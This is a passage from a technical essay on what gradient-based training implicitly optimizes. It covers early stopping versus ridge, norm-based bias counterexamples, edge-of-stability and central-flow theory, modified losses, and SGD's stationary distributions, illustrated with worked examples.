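The cause is the tiny constant added to prevent division by zero, which can determine what a long enough run converges to. As the loss tends to zero, the gradient eventually becomes much smaller than the constant, so dividing by the sum just multiplies the gradient by ten million. The polynomial is nearly linear for such small inputs, so every step becomes a gradient descent step. Without the constant but with a fixed number of rounds, Muon can end up at neither answer. Letting the number of rounds grow slowly during training can bring back the spectral one. This is unlikely to determine how a language model turns out, because text is never fully predictable and batch gradients stay far above the constant.

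Batch size can also matter. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) reports that full-batch Adam tends toward the solution with the largest margin relative to its largest weight, but can lose this bias with small batches. SGD keeps its Euclidean bias at any batch size. *Convergence of Practical Muon* (2026) describes Muon with weight decay and a standard choice of polynomial as optimizing a "dynamic objective" that changes at each step.

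Optimizers leave measurable differences in language models, whether or not these theorems explain them. Qu and colleagues pretrained two models with 561 million parameters on about 11 billion tokens, one with Adam and one with Muon, and tuned them to similar benchmark scores. The Muon model's weight matrices spread their strength over more directions. When the team trained both models further on Wikipedia text, each improved more with the optimizer used to pretrain it. The Muon model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) fell to 71.6% of its starting value with Muon and 73.9% with Adam. The Adam model's fell to 71.0% with Adam and 71.9% with Muon. The gaps are small, but they go in opposite directions, so they can't come from one optimizer being better overall.

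*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a small network in which AdamW and Muon reach different zero-loss regions, and every path between them passes through parameters that fit the data worse.

### Stopping early

Early stopping can also produce a model that doesn't minimize the loss. For least squares, it has nearly the same effect as adding a penalty.

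Near a solution w*, take one direction in which the loss has curvature s, so that the loss is ½s(w − w*)². Gradient flow from zero obeys dw/dt = −s(w − w*), which gives

w(t) = (1 − e^(−ts)) w*

Now suppose that we add a ridge penalty, ½λw², and minimize the sum exactly. Setting the derivative to zero gives s(w − w*) + λw = 0, so

w = s/(s + λ) · w*

Both procedures shrink the full solution toward zero. When ts is small, the first factor is about ts and the second is about s/λ, so they agree if λ = 1/t. When ts is large, both factors approach 1. A least-squares problem with many parameters splits into independent directions like this one, each with its own curvature, so the factors match in the same way in each direction.

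| ts | Stopped at time t: 1 − e^(−ts) | Ridge with λ = 1/t: s/(s + 1/t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 0.750 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.909 |

The factors differ by at most about 0.204. In the two-parameter example, the curvature along (1, 2) is 5, so stopping at t = 0.2 gives (0.63, 1.26), while the matching ridge penalty gives (0.5, 1).

In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) prove that, for any fixed set of inputs, the average squared distance between the estimated and true parameters under early stopping at time t is at most 1.69 times that under ridge with λ = 1/t. If both methods are tuned optimally and the error is averaged over true parameters that point in random directions, the ratio is between 1 and 1.22. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) adds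 that stopping early no longer helps once an explicit ridge penalty is strong enough, as one would expect if the two have the same effect.

No single λ makes the match exact for every curvature, but a penalty that varies by direction does. Setting the two factors equal and solving for the penalty gives

λ(s) = s / (e^(ts) − 1)

At t = 10, this is about 0.095 in a direction with curvature 0.01 and about 0.00005 in a direction with curvature 1. Ali and colleagues show that the stopped run ends at the exact minimizer of the squared loss plus this penalty.

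The fact that the result minimizes a penalized loss is little evidence that this loss guided training. The penalty depends on the data and on the stopping time, so the function being minimized would change throughout the run. Such a penalty would also exist for almost any procedure. If a procedure shrinks each direction by some factor f between 0 and 1, a penalty of s(1 − f)/f on that direction reproduces the shrinkage.

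Early stopping helps deep networks less reliably than it helps least-squares problems. Alongside the random-label experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet with no regularization, and its test accuracy peaked at 63.16% and ended at 59.80%. On CIFAR10, they saw no benefit from stopping early.

### Biases that no fixed function describes

These results suggested that training generally picks, from the solutions that minimize the loss, the one that is smallest by some measure. Researchers hoped to find the right measure, or norm, for each kind of network. In matrix factorization, a model fills in the missing entries of a matrix by training two or more matrices whose product should match the known entries. One conjecture was that gradient descent with small steps and small initial values would find the fit with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular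 values (its stretching factors in different directions).

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, use a 2-by-2 matrix to refute the idea that training chooses the solution with the smallest norm. The top right and bottom left entries should be 1 and the bottom right entry should be 0, but the top left entry, a, is unknown, so every value of a fits perfectly. The fit with a = 0 has the smallest nuclear, Frobenius and spectral norms, and any other norm is also near its minimum only if a is within some bounded range.

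Gradient flow can instead send the top left entry, a, to infinity. The determinant is a times the bottom right entry, minus the product of the other two, which is 0 − 1 = −1 for every perfect fit. But gradient flow can't change the determinant's sign under the assumed kind of initialization, and at least half of random starts have a positive determinant. From those starts, a has to grow without limit to keep the determinant positive as the bottom right entry shrinks to 0 and the other two approach 1. Every norm of the matrix then grows without limit too, although perfect fits with small norms exist.

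Meanwhile, the matrix gets closer to rank 1, where each row is a multiple of the other. At a = 10, its two singular values are about 10.1 and 0.1. Razin and Cohen suggest that a tendency toward low rank describes the bias better than any norm. They prove that no norm or quasi-norm (a slightly looser measure of size) explains gradient flow in all matrix factorization problems, but they don't rule out other kinds of functions.

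Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, come closer to that stronger claim. They study a single ReLU neuron, which outputs w·x when that is positive and 0 otherwise. They prove that no explicit function of the parameters exactly characterizes which solution gradient-based training with squared loss finds, except a constant function, which fits trivially because it ranks all solutions equally. This is plausible because an example affects the neuron's gradient only while the neuron's output on it is positive, so the path training has taken so far partly determines which examples affect its later steps.

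They prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer, except for "balancedness", a relation between the sizes of successive layers' weights that gradient flow preserves. For the single neuron, they also show that a function of the parameters can describe the bias approximately. The impossibility result thus rules out an exact rule that ranks solutions by their parameters alone. A rule that also uses the training data, as the early-stopping penalty does for least squares, is still possible.

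## Finite step sizes and the edge of stability

The linear examples above reach the same solution at any learning rate small enough to converge. Networks with more than one layer multiply parameters together, so the step size can affect which solution training finds.

The smallest such network multiplies its input by a and then by b. With one training example, whose input and correct output are both 1, the squared loss is

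L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

which is zero everywhere on the curve ab = 1. If r is the error ab − 1, the gradient is (rb, ra). Under gradient flow, a² and b² both change at the rate −2rab, so their difference a² − b² stays constant. Gradient descent replaces a with a − ηrb and b with b − ηra. Squaring and subtracting gives

new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²r²) × old (a² − b²)

so every step taken with a nonzero error changes the difference, and it shrinks if ηr is small. On the curve ab = 1 the sharpness is a² + b². Starting from (4, 0), the three processes end as follows:

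| | End point | Final a² − b² | Final sharpness | Threshold 2/η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | (4.01, 0.25) | 16 | 16.12 | none |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.1 | (3.98, 0.25) | 15.75 | 15.88 | 20 |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.2 | (−0.91, −1.09) | −0.36 | 2.03 | 10 |

With η = 0.2, the initial sharpness is about 16, above the threshold of 10. The loss rises from 0.5 to 2.4, 10.1 and then 15.0, drops to 0.7 on the fourth step, and then falls toward zero. The run ends near the flattest solutions on the curve, which have a sharpness of 2.

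Beneventano and Woodworth (2025) study this loss in *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow*. They prove that for learning rates up to a limit (about 0.124 from this starting point), gradient descent ends with a smaller difference between a² and b² than gradient flow does, though the difference is never zero. They also find a trade-off between flatness and speed. In the example, ab comes within 0.02 of 1 after 8 steps at η = 0.1 and after 19 steps at η = 0.2. All the solutions here compute the same function, so the choice among them doesn't affect predictions, but in larger networks it can.

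### A modified loss for small steps

*Implicit Gradient Regularization* (Barrett and Dherin, 2020) describes the effect of step size using backward error analysis, a tool from numerical analysis. This involves looking for a flow that gradient descent follows more closely than it follows gradient flow.

Write g for the gradient and H for the Hessian, and suppose the new flow is dw/dt = −g + ηf, where f is an unknown correction. Over a time η, the flow moves w by η times its velocity plus ½η² times its acceleration. To leading order the acceleration is Hg, because the velocity −g changes at the rate −H(−g) as w moves. The total movement is

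−ηg + η²(f + ½Hg) + terms of order η³

A gradient descent step moves w by exactly −ηg, so f has to be −½Hg. The gradient of ‖g‖² is 2Hg, which makes f equal to −¼∇‖g‖². The corrected flow is therefore ordinary gradient flow on a modified loss:

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

A single step of gradient descent differs from gradient flow on the modified loss by an amount of order η³, compared with η² for gradient flow on L. In the earlier example with loss ½(w − 3)², ten steps of gradient descent reached 1.954 and gradient flow on L reached 1.896. Gradient flow on the modified loss reaches 1.950.

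For the two-layer example, the modified loss is L × (1 + ½η(a² + b²)), which favors paths on which a² + b² is smaller. But the modified loss, like L, is zero on the whole curve ab = 1, so it doesn't favor any solution over another. Barrett and Dherin note that the two losses share their global minima in general, and that local minima of L remain local minima of the modified loss. So even if the modified loss is considered the true objective, explaining which solution training reached still requires knowing the starting point and the path.

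The approximation also requires a small η. With η = 0.01, flow on the modified loss accounts for about 85% of the tiny drop in a² − b² from its starting value of 16. With η = 0.1, it accounts for only about 10% of the drop.

In Barrett and Dherin's experiments with digit and image classifiers, larger learning rates led to flatter solutions and lower test error. Explicitly adding the gradient penalty to the loss also raised test accuracy. These results are good evidence that such a penalty helps, but weaker evidence that real runs follow the modified loss, since a large learning rate may help in other ways.

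The penalty also exists only relative to gradient flow. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) uses it as a test case for a method of measuring implicit bias, and has to compare gradient descent with gradient flow to detect it. A full-batch gradient descent step is exactly −η∇L, so comparing it with −η∇L would show no difference.

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derive a version for SGD. If each pass through the data consists of m batches with losses L₁ to Lₘ, the modified loss is

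L + (η/4m) (‖∇L₁‖² + … + ‖∇Lₘ‖²)

This equals the full-batch version plus η/4 times the average squared distance between a batch's gradient and the full gradient. It therefore penalizes regions where the gradient varies between batches as well as regions where the loss is steep.

Unlike the full-batch penalty, this one can move the minimum. Suppose two examples have the losses ½(w − 2)² and (3/2)(w − 4)². Their average is lowest at w = 3.5. With η = 0.1 and one example per batch, the modified loss is lowest at about 3.533. If SGD goes through the two examples in a random order on every pass, the value of w at the end of a pass averages about 3.541 in the long run, which is much closer to the minimum of the modified loss than to that of the stated loss. If a model can fit every example exactly, though, the two losses again share their global minima.

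Smith and colleagues found that adding their penalty explicitly could close the gap in test accuracy between small and large learning rates. Their formula describes the average over all possible batch orders, not any single run. It also assumes that the learning rate times the number of batches per pass is small, which they call "an extreme approximation".

Adam has a different correction, which can have the opposite sign. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) derives a term that involves roughly the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The term typically makes this sum harder to reduce, but it can penalize the sum instead, depending on Adam's settings and the stage of training.

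### The next correction is not a gradient

One might hope to keep adding terms until the modified loss describes gradient descent exactly. Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability*, give the next correction to the velocity:

−η² (⅓H²g + (1/12)∇³L[g, g])

The last term comes from the third derivatives of the loss, combined with the gradient twice.

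A short calculation shows that this correction usually isn't the gradient of anything. The gradient of the number gᵀHg is 2H²g + ∇³L[g, g]. Using this to replace the third-derivative term turns the bracket into

(1/6)H²g + (1/12)∇(gᵀHg)

The second part is a gradient, which leaves H²g to check. A smooth vector field can be a gradient only if its matrix of derivatives is symmetric. For H²g, that matrix is H³ + ∇³L[Hg] + HK, where K = ∇³L[g] is the rate at which the Hessian changes as the parameters move along g. The first two terms are always symmetric, but HK is symmetric only if H and K commute.

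H and K always commute when there is only one parameter, and also when the loss is quadratic, because K is then zero. At (4, 0) in the two-layer example, H has rows (0, −1) and (−1, 16), and K has rows (0, −32) and (−32, 0). Their product HK has 0 in the top right corner and −512 in the bottom left, so it isn't symmetric, and H and K don't commute. So in general, no modified loss has a gradient flow that matches gradient descent to this order. The modified loss describes gradient descent well for small steps, but it can't in general be refined into an exact objective.

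Small steps still lower L itself, as the classical theory guarantees. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Self-Stabilization*, state that if the sharpness is never above ℓ, the drop at each step is at least

½η(2 − ηℓ)‖∇L‖²

As long as η is below 2/ℓ, L is therefore a Lyapunov function for gradient descent, meaning a function that decreases along every path of a process, whether or not the process follows the function's gradient exactly. So training lowers the loss in this regime, though this doesn't determine which path it takes.

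Adding infinitely many corrections doesn't solve the problem either. Rosca and colleagues note that the full series usually diverges, including whenever the sharpness exceeds 1/η. In the earlier example, with curvature 15 and η = 0.1, gradient descent jumps back and forth over the minimum at 0. A smooth flow on the line can't do this because it would stop on reaching 0. Rosca and colleagues avoid this obstacle by using a flow through the complex numbers, but Cohen and colleagues report that this flow can't track the long-term path of gradient descent at the edge of stability.

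### Oscillations that reduce sharpness

Small-step theory stops being accurate at the edge of stability. In one example from Cohen and colleagues, gradient descent trains an image classifier with a learning rate of 0.01, so the threshold 2/η is 200. The sharpness rises for about 2,900 steps until it reaches 200. Researchers call this rise progressive sharpening and don't yet have a general explanation for it.

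Once the sharpness passes the threshold, the parameters jump back and forth along the most curved direction, a little farther each time, and the loss goes up. On a quadratic loss this would continue forever. In the network, the sharpness instead drops below 200, the jumps shrink, and the sharpness begins to rise again, repeating the cycle. The loss falls over hundreds of steps, although it rises on many individual steps.

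The drop in sharpness comes from the third derivatives of the loss. Let w̄ be the center of the oscillation, u the most curved direction, x the current displacement along it, and S the sharpness. The gradient at the displaced point is approximately

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S

The middle term causes the oscillation. It changes sign with x, so its effects largely cancel over two steps. The last term depends on x², so it has the same sign on both sides of the valley. Each step therefore also moves the parameters slightly down the gradient of the sharpness, and this movement grows with the oscillation. Damian and colleagues call this self-stabilization. The code does not compute the sharpness or compare it with a threshold.

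A toy loss shows the cycle:

L(x, y) = ½yx² − y

Near x = 0 the sharpness is y. A gradient step multiplies x by 1 − ηy and adds η(1 − ½x²) to y. With η = 0.1, the stability threshold is y = 20. While x is tiny, y rises by almost 0.1 per step. After y passes 20, |x| starts to grow, and once x² exceeds 2, y starts to fall. When y drops below 20, |x| shrinks until y can rise again. Damian and colleagues show that equations of this form are a version of the predator–prey model, with the oscillation as the predator and the sharpness as the prey.

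### Descent with a limit on sharpness

The individual jumps are hard to predict, especially when several directions oscillate at once. Cohen and colleagues instead derive an equation for the average path, which they call the central flow. With one oscillating direction it is

dw/dt = −η (∇L + ½σ²∇S)

where σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation, and time counts steps. They find σ² by requiring the sharpness to stay at 2/η. In the toy example this gives σ² = 2, the value at which the upward and downward pushes on y balance.

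More simply, the same equation means that the central flow descends the loss while staying in the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. Below this threshold, it is gradient flow. At the threshold, it removes the part of the loss gradient that would increase the sharpness and follows what is left. If the toy loss had a third parameter z, which contributed a term ½(z − 3)², the central flow would hold y at 20 while z continued toward 3.

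Cohen and colleagues compared the central flow with real runs on several kinds of network. The central flow stayed close to the real runs in parameter space, while gradient flow moved far from them. In one stretch of training with three oscillating directions, the central flow also predicted the average size of each oscillation. These are demanding tests because the flow has to predict the parameters themselves, not just the shape of the loss curve. The match gets worse at very large learning rates and in runs with large spikes, and these problems are more common with cross-entropy than with squared loss. The experiments use the full data set at every step, and the derivation is heuristic.

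Cohen and colleagues prove that the loss never rises along the central flow, even though it rises on many real steps. The loss falls more slowly than it would under gradient flow, because the central flow excludes the part of the gradient that would increase the sharpness. The average loss in the real run is higher than the loss on the central flow by the total variance of the oscillations divided by η, which is 2/0.1 = 20 in the toy example. The training curve that developers see therefore includes loss from oscillating across the valley as well as the loss at the valley floor.

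The gradient-norm penalty does not capture this behavior. Cohen and colleagues find that adding it makes gradient flow a slightly better approximation of gradient descent while the sharpness is below 2/η, but that the approximation fails at the edge of stability. The toy loss shows why. At x = 0 its gradient is (0, −1), whose squared length is 1 for every y, so the penalty does nothing to stop y from rising. Gradient flow on the modified loss therefore carries y past 20, where gradient descent starts to oscillate if x is even slightly displaced from 0. These results suggest that Barrett and Dherin's approximation holds mainly before training reaches the edge, although they had thought it covered much of the range of learning rates used in practice.

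Damian and colleagues describe gradient descent at the edge of stability as implicitly minimizing L(w) subject to S(w) ≤ 2/η. They prove, under several assumptions and for a single oscillating direction, that gradient descent stays close to a path of projected descent on this constrained problem. In this description, the learning rate sets the speed of training and also the region available to it, much as weight decay sets the size of the box for AdamW.

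I think this is a better candidate for the objective of full-batch training than the loss plus a gradient penalty, because it predicts the path in the regime where networks spend much of training. But many points can satisfy the limit and have zero loss, so the starting point still matters. The central flow also assumes that training starts below the threshold. The two-layer run with η = 0.2 started above it and ended at a sharpness of 2.03, far below the limit of 10. The limit ruled out settling at a solution sharper than 10, but it didn't determine which of the flatter solutions training found.

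Cohen and colleagues suggest that one could view the central flow as the "true" training process and the actual steps as a noisy way to carry it out that takes less compute. This reverses the usual view, in which the flow approximates the steps. It is reasonable for explaining where the parameters go over thousands of steps, but the computer still takes gradient steps on L and never calculates the central flow.

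Other optimizers have their own central flows. For RMSProp, which is Adam without the running average of gradients, Cohen and colleagues find that the oscillations steer training toward regions of lower curvature, where the optimizer can take larger steps.

### Loss functions on pairs of steps

Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, considers losses with a steep valley and a much weaker slope along its floor. As the slope becomes weaker relative to the walls, the motion separates into fast jumps across the valley, slower cycles of rising and falling sharpness, and a still slower movement along the floor, which is the central flow. Berthier presents this as a formal derivation, not a rigorous proof, and notes that the central flow gives the wrong prediction for some artificially constructed losses.

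*The Origin of Edge of Stability* asks why training should reach the threshold in the first place. It defines a function of two successive parameter settings, w and w′, called the edge coupling:

A(w, w′) = L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η)

Setting its gradient with respect to w to zero gives w′ = w − η∇L(w), which is the gradient descent step. Setting its gradients with respect to both w and w′ to zero gives the points where gradient descent stops and the pairs of points it alternates between forever.

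The paper also derives an exact identity for any run. If d is the change in the parameters at one step and c is a weighted average of the curvature along that step, then

sum over steps of ‖d‖² (2/η − c) = 2 × (total fall in the loss)

A loss with a lower bound can fall only by a finite amount. So if the sum of the squared step lengths grows without bound, the average curvature along the steps can't stay a fixed distance below 2/η. If the steps shrink fast enough for the sum to stay finite, the identity doesn't require this. In the two-layer run with η = 0.1, the sum is only about 0.25, and the average curvature is about 16, below 2/η = 20. The theorem thus explains why long runs with large steps reach the edge of stability, but it doesn't show that every run must.

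The edge coupling encodes the update rule neatly, but it isn't the objective of training either, because gradient descent doesn't minimize it. Regis (2026), in *Variational Structure at the Edge of Stability*, points out that it equals 2L when the two settings coincide, and extends it to optimizers with momentum (a running average of past steps). Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, rewrite it in terms of the midpoint between two successive settings and half the distance between them (the oscillation). They derive a smooth model of training, called rod flow, that moves the midpoint to decrease the function and the oscillation to increase it. Such a process can settle at a point that is a minimum in some directions and a maximum in others.

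Regis and Chewi also derive the central flow from the same function and extend both flows to Adam and AdamW. The central flow averages over the cycles in sharpness, while the rod flow keeps them. Which flow to call "the path of training" therefore depends partly on how much detail one wants to average away.

### Evidence from language models

Most of this theory concerns full-batch training, but developers train language models on mini-batches with AdamW or Muon. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, tested more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 pretraining runs of models with 43 million to 787 million parameters.

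When training uses mini-batches, the sharpness alone no longer gives the stability threshold, because the curvature also varies from batch to batch. Cai and colleagues replaced the loss around each checkpoint with a quadratic approximation and simulated training on it at several learning rates. They counted a checkpoint as at the edge of stability if the simulation became unstable at a learning rate close to the one used in training. In one example, the simulation stayed stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times that learning rate but became unstable at 1.2 times.

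By this test, the edge of stability is common in language-model pretraining but not universal. It tends to disappear when the batch size is small. In runs with one of the smaller models, training spent more time at the edge with batches of 512 or 1,024 sequences than with batches of 256. The edge of stability also disappears when the learning rate becomes small enough. After a moderate cut in the learning rate, training can return to the edge, but after a large cut it did not return during the rest of the observed run. The learning rate can also be too high. At a peak of 0.04, the simulations became unstable at about a tenth of the real learning rate, and the trained model had a higher final loss.

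Cai and colleagues found a second way quadratic approximations fail, which they call the edge of convexity. The loss curves slightly downward in some directions, so the quadratic model diverges at any learning rate, even though the real run remains stable. They had to correct for this before they could test for the edge of stability. The downward curvature was usually less than a tenth of the largest upward curvature, but it appeared throughout pretraining.

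When gradient descent on a one-parameter quadratic loss is at the threshold of instability, each step leaves the loss unchanged and the next step exactly reverses it. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that these signs do not all appear together in models of 22 million to 1 billion parameters trained using Muon without momentum. A measure of sharpness suited to Muon still levels off near 2/η, and steps still reach the point where the expected loss barely changes, but successive updates are far from exact reversals. The paper also cites work by Kalra and colleagues that found rising sharpness and behavior resembling the edge of stability in AdamW models with up to 7 billion parameters.

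These studies show that the learning rate and curvature often interact in language models as they do in smaller networks, but not that a limit on sharpness predicts which language model a run produces. Cohen and colleagues left a central flow for batch training as an open problem, and the tests by Cai and colleagues measure local stability, not long-term paths. The limit also changes during a run, because lowering the learning rate toward the end raises 2/η and allows training to enter regions that were previously too sharp. If the objective is to minimize the loss under a limit on sharpness, then a learning-rate schedule changes the objective during training, even though the stated loss stays the same.

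## Gradient noise and training as approximate Bayesian inference

The central flow describes training on the full data set. With batches, gradient noise keeps a run moving for as long as the learning rate stays above zero, so it visits a range of parameter settings, some more often than others, without stopping at any of them. Eventually, the share of time it spends in each region may settle to fixed values, which make up its stationary distribution. This suggests that the target of training is a distribution rather than a minimum.

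Bayesian statistics already works with distributions over parameters. It starts from a prior, which gives every parameter setting w a probability before any data come in. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability that each setting assigns to the data, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior. If the prior is flat and the loss L(w) is the negative log probability of each example, averaged over N examples, the posterior is proportional to exp(−N L(w)). It is highest where the loss is lowest, but it also gives some probability to settings with a slightly higher loss.

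### Sampling around one minimum

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, show how to tune SGD so that its stationary distribution comes close to a posterior. They keep the learning rate constant and model SGD's hovering around a minimum as an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which behaves like a particle on a spring under random kicks. This takes four assumptions:

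- the gradient noise follows a bell curve;
- its size and shape stay the same throughout the region that SGD visits;
- the steps are small enough to treat time as continuous;
- the loss in that region is close to quadratic and curves upward in every direction.

Along one direction, the loss has curvature A and a single example's gradient has variance C. With learning rate η and batch size b, the stationary distribution is a bell curve around the minimum with variance ηC/(2bA). The posterior given N training examples is a bell curve with the same center and variance 1/(NA), so the two agree if η = 2b/(NC).

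For example, if the toy loss ½(w−3)² has 1,000 training examples, half with the correct value 2 and half with 4, then A and C are both 1 and the posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.032. At a learning rate of 0.1, SGD's standard deviation is about 0.23, seven times the posterior's. A learning rate of 0.002 makes the two match.

When there are many parameters, a single learning rate can make the stationary distribution match the posterior exactly only if the noise is equally strong in every direction. Otherwise, Mandt and colleagues choose the learning rate that minimizes the KL divergence from the stationary distribution to the posterior. This measure of mismatch is zero only when the two distributions are the same. They also prove that multiplying each gradient by the right multiple of the inverse noise covariance matrix makes the match exact. That matrix has an entry for every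 pair of parameters, so it is impractical for large models.

These results concern what SGD can do when tuned for inference, but developers normally choose learning rates for speed and stability, and lower them toward the end of a run. The theory also covers only the neighborhood of one minimum. Mandt and colleagues note that their assumptions often fail in the early search phase, when a run settles on one minimum rather than another.

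*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives a condition under which SGD would also select minima in a Bayesian way. If the gradient noise were constant and equally strong in every direction, SGD would be a form of Langevin sampling, which draws parameters with probability proportional to exp(−loss/temperature). The temperature would be proportional to the noise scale. At the right temperature, the probability of finding the parameters near a given minimum is proportional to the evidence for that minimum, which depends on its width as well as its depth. A wide minimum can therefore be more likely than a slightly deeper but narrow one.

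### Noise that varies from place to place

Real gradient noise need not be constant. With one parameter θ, we can work out exactly what happens when it varies. Let D(θ) be the strength of the noise at θ, and let 1/β = η/(2b). In continuous time, SGD follows

dθ = −L′(θ) dt + √(2D(θ)/β) dW

where dW is a small random kick. If p(θ) is the probability density, the net flow of probability past a point is

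−L′p − (1/β)(Dp)′

The first term is the pull of the loss, and the second is the spreading due to noise. On a line, a stationary distribution with nothing entering or leaving at the ends has no net flow anywhere. Setting the flow to zero gives (Dp)′ = −β(L′/D)(Dp), whose solution is

p(θ) ∝ (1/D) exp(−β ∫ L′/D dθ)

If D is 1 everywhere, the density reduces to exp(−βL), which peaks where the loss is lowest. If instead L = ½θ², D = exp(θ) and 1/β = 0.1, the noise grows with θ. The density then peaks where θ = −0.1 exp(θ), at about −0.091, although the loss is lowest at 0. In general, the peaks are at the minima of L + D/β, another modified loss, whose D/β term penalizes noise much as the finite-step SGD penalty does.

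In this example, the parameter spends about 54% of its time below 0, but its average position is almost exactly 0 because it strays farther on the noisy side, so the shift is not a steady push to the left. The most likely point also depends on the coordinates. If we relabel each outcome θ as −2exp(−θ/2), which makes the noise constant, the density per unit of the new coordinate peaks at θ ≈ −0.048. The process is the same in both coordinates, so a peak in the density is a poor candidate for the objective of training.

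In the Alignment Forum post *SGD's Bias*, johnswentworth (2021) derives this effect for SGD in any number of dimensions and describes it as a drift toward regions where the gradient varies less between samples. He compares it to the drift of a pollen grain in water that is warmer on one side. The grain moves quickly in the warm region and slowly in the cold one, so it takes longer to leave the cold region. He suspects that the effect favors models whose modular structure reflects that of their environment, but says he has little theory or evidence for this.

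Steven Byrnes doubted that the effect was real. He pointed out that air molecules get stuck in the gaps of a pile of rocks, but air at a constant temperature is no denser there than in the rest of the room. He wondered whether it matters if the strength of a random step depends on where the step starts or where it ends.

johnswentworth replied with a random walk in which each state has its own rate of leaving and the walker is equally likely to go left or right. If the walker leaves one state twice as fast as the neighboring state, it spends half as much time there. He thought this supported Byrnes's idea about starting points, and Byrnes accepted the explanation. The distinction matters for SGD, which computes each batch gradient before it moves. If the noise depended on the end of the step instead, the factor 1/D would disappear from the density above, and the peak would be at 0. The effect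 is therefore real in this model, but that doesn't tell us whether it is large enough to matter in a network.

### A potential that differs from the loss

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Performs Variational Inference, Converges to Limit Cycles*, make the boldest claim about what SGD minimizes. Imagine starting many runs and tracking the distribution ρ of their parameters over time. They prove that SGD, in the continuous approximation, steadily lowers

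F(ρ) = (average of Φ under ρ) − (η/2b) × (entropy of ρ)

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one outcome is certain and about 2.08 (the natural logarithm of 8) when eight outcomes are equally likely. The first term favors parameters where the potential, a function Φ, is low. The second favors a more spread-out distribution and has more weight when the learning rate is high or the batches are small.

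The potential is generally not the loss. They prove that the two coincide only if the noise is isotropic, meaning equally strong in every direction and at every parameter setting. They measured the noise in small networks, including one with 13,338 weights trained on handwritten digits and one with 26,982 weights trained on CIFAR images, and found that it was far from isotropic. The rank of its covariance matrix, which is the number of independent directions in which the noise pushes, was between 0.3% and 2% of the number of weights. This conflicts with Mandt and colleagues' analysis, which assumes noise in every direction.

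A two-parameter example shows how different the potential can be. Suppose the loss is ½x² + (3/2)y², and the noise always pushes x and y by the same amount. Solving for the stationary distribution gives

Φ = 2x² − 6xy + 6y²

The loss and the potential are both lowest at (0, 0), but the points (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) have the same loss, 0.875, and different potentials, 0.5 and 6.5. With 1/β = 1, the density is about 400 times as high at the first point as at the second.

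In the same example, the parameters circulate clockwise around the minimum, averaged over many kicks. Each kick moves them out along the diagonal. The loss then pulls y back three times as fast as x, so they return by a different route, below the diagonal if the kick was upward. Chaudhari and Soatto write j for the circulating part of the motion and conclude that SGD's most likely paths are closed loops.

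Their argument assumes that j has zero divergence, so it moves runs around without gathering them or spreading them out, like an incompressible fluid. j is then perpendicular to the gradient of Φ, so the loops stay at a constant potential. The assumption holds when the loss is quadratic and the noise constant, as in this example. For networks in general, they take it from thermodynamics, where it guarantees that entropy production is never negative.

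The evidence that network weights move in loops during training is weaker than the evidence that gradient noise is low-rank. Chaudhari and Soatto trained a tiny network for 100,000 passes through the data. They found slow components in the movement of its weights and correlations between distant times, neither of which pure random motion would produce. A slow drift along a flat valley could produce both without any loop. They also give an example in which the parameters circle a saddle point, but the force in it isn't the gradient of any loss.

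The theorem that F falls during training is also not evidence that SGD has an objective. Φ is defined as −(η/2b) times the logarithm of the stationary density, so F equals (η/2b) times the KL divergence from ρ to the stationary distribution, up to a constant. Any memoryless random process moves closer to its stationary distribution by this measure. The work's informative finding is that the loss alone does so little to determine the stationary distribution.

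Chaudhari and Soatto also state that Φ depends only on the architecture and the data, not on the learning rate or the batch size. This is false in the one-parameter example above, where Φ is lowest at −0.091 when 1/β is 0.1 and at about −0.0099 when 1/β is 0.01. The claim requires noise that is roughly the same at every parameter setting. They found nearly identical noise spectra at three stages of training, but a spectrum shows only the strengths of the noise, not its directions. They also acknowledge that developers train deep networks for only a few passes over the data, which may be too few to reach a stationary distribution.

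### Label noise

A unique stationary distribution may not exist. In the earlier example where every point on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits the data, the gradient of the loss on the single training example is zero all along the line, so SGD stops at the first point it reaches on the line. SGD also stops when any network fits every example exactly under squared loss, because every batch gradient is zero there.

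Label noise, or randomly changing the correct answers during training, keeps SGD moving. Suppose the correct answer in the two-layer loss ½(ab − 1)² is randomly set to 0.5 or 1.5 on each step instead of 1. This only adds a constant to the expected loss, so the minima are still the points where ab = 1. As before, each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²r², where r is the error on that step. Without label noise, this difference stops shrinking as r goes to zero, but label noise keeps r² at around 0.25 or a little higher, so the difference shrinks for as long as training continues. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a start near (4, 0.25), the difference halves about every 26,000 steps. The run slowly moves along the valley of solutions from a sharpness of about 16 toward the flattest solutions, where the sharpness is 2.

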